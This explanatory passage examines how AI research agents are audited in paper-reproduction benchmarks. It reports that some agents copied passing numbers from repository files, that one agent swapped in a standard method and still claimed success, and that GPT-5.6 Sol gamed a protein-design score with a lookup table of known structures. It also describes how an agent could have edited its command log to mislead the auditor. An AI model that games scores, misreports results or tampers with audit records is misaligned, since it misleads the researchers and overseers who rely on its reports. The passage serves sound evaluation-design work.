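Repeating every experiment takes a lot of compute when an agent may use up to 96 GPU hours per paper, as in RECLAIM. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit the records of each run instead. The model can read the agent's files and logs and run its own short scripts.

At the end of a run, the agent submits a report that lists what it ran, the command that produced the score, the measured value and the files that support it. The auditor's instructions describe this report as a set of claims to verify, and tell the auditor to start its grade at zero and raise it only for evidence it can cite.

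SharpZO, the paper with the 79.42% target on satellite images, shows how this works. It adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without the backward pass that training normally requires. Suppose an agent reports 79.1%. The auditor would check it in roughly this order:

1. It finds the 79.42% in the paper and notes the settings behind it: a particular version of CLIP (ViT-B/16), 16 training images per class, and the test set of EuroSAT, the satellite image collection.
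2. It opens the log that the agent cites for 79.1% and looks for the command that printed the number. Without such a command, the number earns no credit.
3. It checks whether that command ran SharpZO with the right version of CLIP and the right number of training images, and whether it used the full test set.
4. If the log leaves any doubt, it calculates the accuracy again from the agent's saved predictions.
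5. It compares the result with the target. Where a paper states no tolerance, the measured value may differ by up to 5%, so anything from 75.4% to 83.4% would count.

The auditor applied the fourth step to a run on Toto, a forecasting model. The agent had measured an error of 0.6166 against a target of 0.617. The auditor combined the agent's raw predictions using the paper's method and got the same value.

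The auditor scores each run from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. It also flags problems as low, medium or high severity. A separate program applies the consequences of these flags, so the auditor can't overlook them. Any high-severity flag sets the score to zero. High-severity problems include a number copied from the paper, a constant written into the code, and the result of an easier experiment reported as the target result. An agent that runs the right experiment and honestly reports a result that clearly doesn't match the paper's can still get 6 points.

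The audit depends on the records, but the agent could write to the folder that held its command log, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check that would detect a change. An agent could in principle have added a command that never ran. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

### The right number from the wrong experiment

A number can come from a real computation and still not reproduce the paper's result. One RECLAIM paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how a language model normalises its internal signals. The paper reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. The released code never applied the method because of a mismatch in an option's name. The agent noticed this, corrected it and confirmed that the model's outputs changed. It then measured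 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it.

The auditor counted this as a reproduction, with a score of 8. But the result without the method, 25.07, is closer to the target than the result with it, 24.93. Any tolerance that includes 24.93 should include 25.07 too. An agent could therefore have matched the number without using the method, and only a check of the settings would have caught the omission.

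The method's benefit also shrank, from 0.97 in the paper to 0.14 in the agent's runs. The auditor noted the smaller gap but accepted it because the agent had disclosed that it trained each version only once. An evaluator who cares about the finding should set a target for the difference between the two results. For Late Pruning, this means requiring a gain of about 3.6 points as well as an accuracy of about 74.8%.

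In another run, the target was 79.01% accuracy for a compressed image classifier trained with a special update rule. The paper had no released code, so the agent, built on Muse Spark 1.2, wrote the rule itself. Its version reached only 11.8% after two passes through the data. The agent switched to a standard training method, got 89.26% and reported a success. The accuracy was real, but the auditor gave the run zero because the agent had in effect tested the approach that the paper argues against.

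The auditor can also be too strict. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the paper's trained object detector and got 46.3%, matching the published figure. The auditor gave it 4 points because the target included training the detector as well as evaluating it. But the agents' instructions were to evaluate a released model instead of retraining it when that evaluation is the paper's main result, so the agent had some reason to think it was doing what the task required.

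### Claimed and confirmed successes

The agents' own verdicts were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agents claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed. Judged by the agents' own claims, MiniMax-M2.7 would rank well ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although it reproduced far fewer papers.

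To test the auditor, Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade the 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run was a reproduction had an F1 score of 0.82 against theirs. If the graders, like the auditor, had confirmed 73 runs, both would have confirmed about 60 of the same runs, and each would have confirmed about 13 that the other did not. The total could then be about right even though many individual verdicts were wrong. Only one person graded each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

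A second model then read each run and labelled the main reason for its outcome. In nine of the 400 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, then reported a passing number it found in a file from the paper's repository. MiniMax-M2.7 did this four times, Muse Spark 1.2 three times and the other two agents once each. These numbers came from files on the agent's machine, not from the model's memory. All nine cases involved papers with released code, since the other papers had no such file to copy from.

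Nine is probably a minimum, because each run got only one label. Still, reporting an unmeasured number seems to have been much rarer than measuring the wrong thing. In 46 runs the main problem was running the wrong experiment, and in another 38 it was testing the wrong model or data. Similarly, fewer than one in twenty of the auditor's 641 flags concerned a number copied from the paper's text or a constant in the code.

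The agents rarely copied numbers, possibly because they had been told that an adversarial auditor would trace every number to the command that produced it. Agents without that warning might copy more often, as agents did in ReplicationBench when they could see the paper's numbers.

RECLAIM's agents had the target number in their instructions, so a copied target is not evidence of recall. It would suggest recall only if the evaluator had left the number out of the instructions and masked it in the paper and the repository.

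### A generator that returned known proteins

In ReproBAIT, the agent submits a tool rather than a number. Muthupandiyan and colleagues run the tool on a separate machine and measure its performance themselves, so an agent can't get a good score by reciting a number. They also stop any programs the agent left running and check that the submitted files don't change during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol still got nearly perfect scores on one task without building what the task asked for.

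The agents had to rebuild the part of RFdiffusion3 that generates protein backbones, the three-dimensional paths of protein chains. They received 51,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public database, to train a generator. The evaluators then requested 100 backbones from each agent's tool.

The main score was the share of backbones that were "designable". For each backbone, one program designed a sequence of amino acids to fit it, and another predicted the shape that sequence would fold into. The backbone counted as designable if the predicted shape matched it to within 1.5 ångströms, about the length of a chemical bond. The released version of RFdiffusion3 produced 95 designable backbones out of 100.

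GPT-5.6 Sol's six attempts passed on between 85 and 100. Its tool was a lookup table that returned known structures of real proteins. These do well on this test because each already has a sequence that folds into it.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues found the shortcut with a second measurement. They compared each backbone with the structures in the Protein Data Bank using the TM-score, which is 1 for identical shapes, and counted a score of 0.95 or more as a near-copy. Between 86% and 98% of GPT-5.6 Sol's backbones were near-copies, compared with 0% for every other attempt they could measure.

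Other measurements would not have shown it. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with the released tool and with Claude Opus 5's two best attempts. Helices and strands are the two main regular shapes in proteins.

| | Released tool | GPT-5.6 Sol, six attempts | Claude Opus 5, two best attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designable backbones, out of 100 | 95 | 85–100 | 55 and 57 |
| Groups of similar shapes | 30 | 60–72 | 25 and 42 |
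| Share in helices | 51% | 24–45% | 97% and 98% |
| Share in strands | 40% | 41–61% | Under 1% |
| Near-copies of known structures | Not reported | 86–98% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's backbones were more varied than the released tool's and had a realistic mix of helices and strands, as expected of real proteins. Claude Opus 5 produced new backbones, but almost all were made of helices. An evaluator who checked only for variety and realism would have become more confident in GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup table.

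There were two further reasons to check a score close to 100% before treating it as a success. Judging by the GPU bills, GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on this task took about 1.4 hours on average, compared with 11 hours or more for the other models. The paper's own training code also produced no designable backbones within the same 12-hour limit.

These results came from the supplied data, not from recall. The agent had thousands of suitable structures on its machine and needed only to return some of them. Without them, the model would have had to recall 100 backbones of 100 to 200 amino acids each. That is 45,000 coordinates, even at an average length of 150 and only one point per amino acid. The recall checks on these six attempts also found no sign of recall.

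The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Choosing a tool published after the model's training cutoff would not have prevented this shortcut, because the structures came with the task. The evaluator couldn't withhold the structures either, because the agent needed them to train a generator. Measuring how much of the output is new helps, as does reading the submitted code.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues did measure this for the closed tool, which designs molecules. The main score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, so a program could do well by returning some of the million molecules supplied for training. But in every attempt, at least 80% of the distinct valid molecules were not in the supplied set, so the agents hadn't simply copied it.

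An evaluator can choose a second measurement by asking how a program that had learned nothing could score well on the first. In a test of Late Pruning, such a program might look up each test question in the training files. The evaluator can prevent this by testing the submitted model on questions that are not in those files.

### Remembered code still produces measured numbers

Suppose an agent writes out the original training loop for Late Pruning from memory, runs it and measures 74.8% accuracy. The script works on a fresh machine, an auditor can trace the number to a real training run with the right settings, and the accuracy holds up on new questions. The agent passes every check of where the number came from. These checks can detect an agent that recites a result without running the experiment, but not one that remembers the program instead of working it out from the paper.

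An evaluator can get further evidence by tracing where the agent's code changes came from, as well as its numbers. In one RECLAIM run, the released program ignored a setting called gamma and used 0.5 instead of the 0.9 that the target required. The agent corrected this and measured 98.90% against a target of 98.89%. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the transcript shows the agent finding the fault in the code before changing it. If the agent had changed the line without opening the file, recall would have been a more likely explanation. But opening the file first doesn't rule out recall, because a model that remembered the fault would know which file to open.
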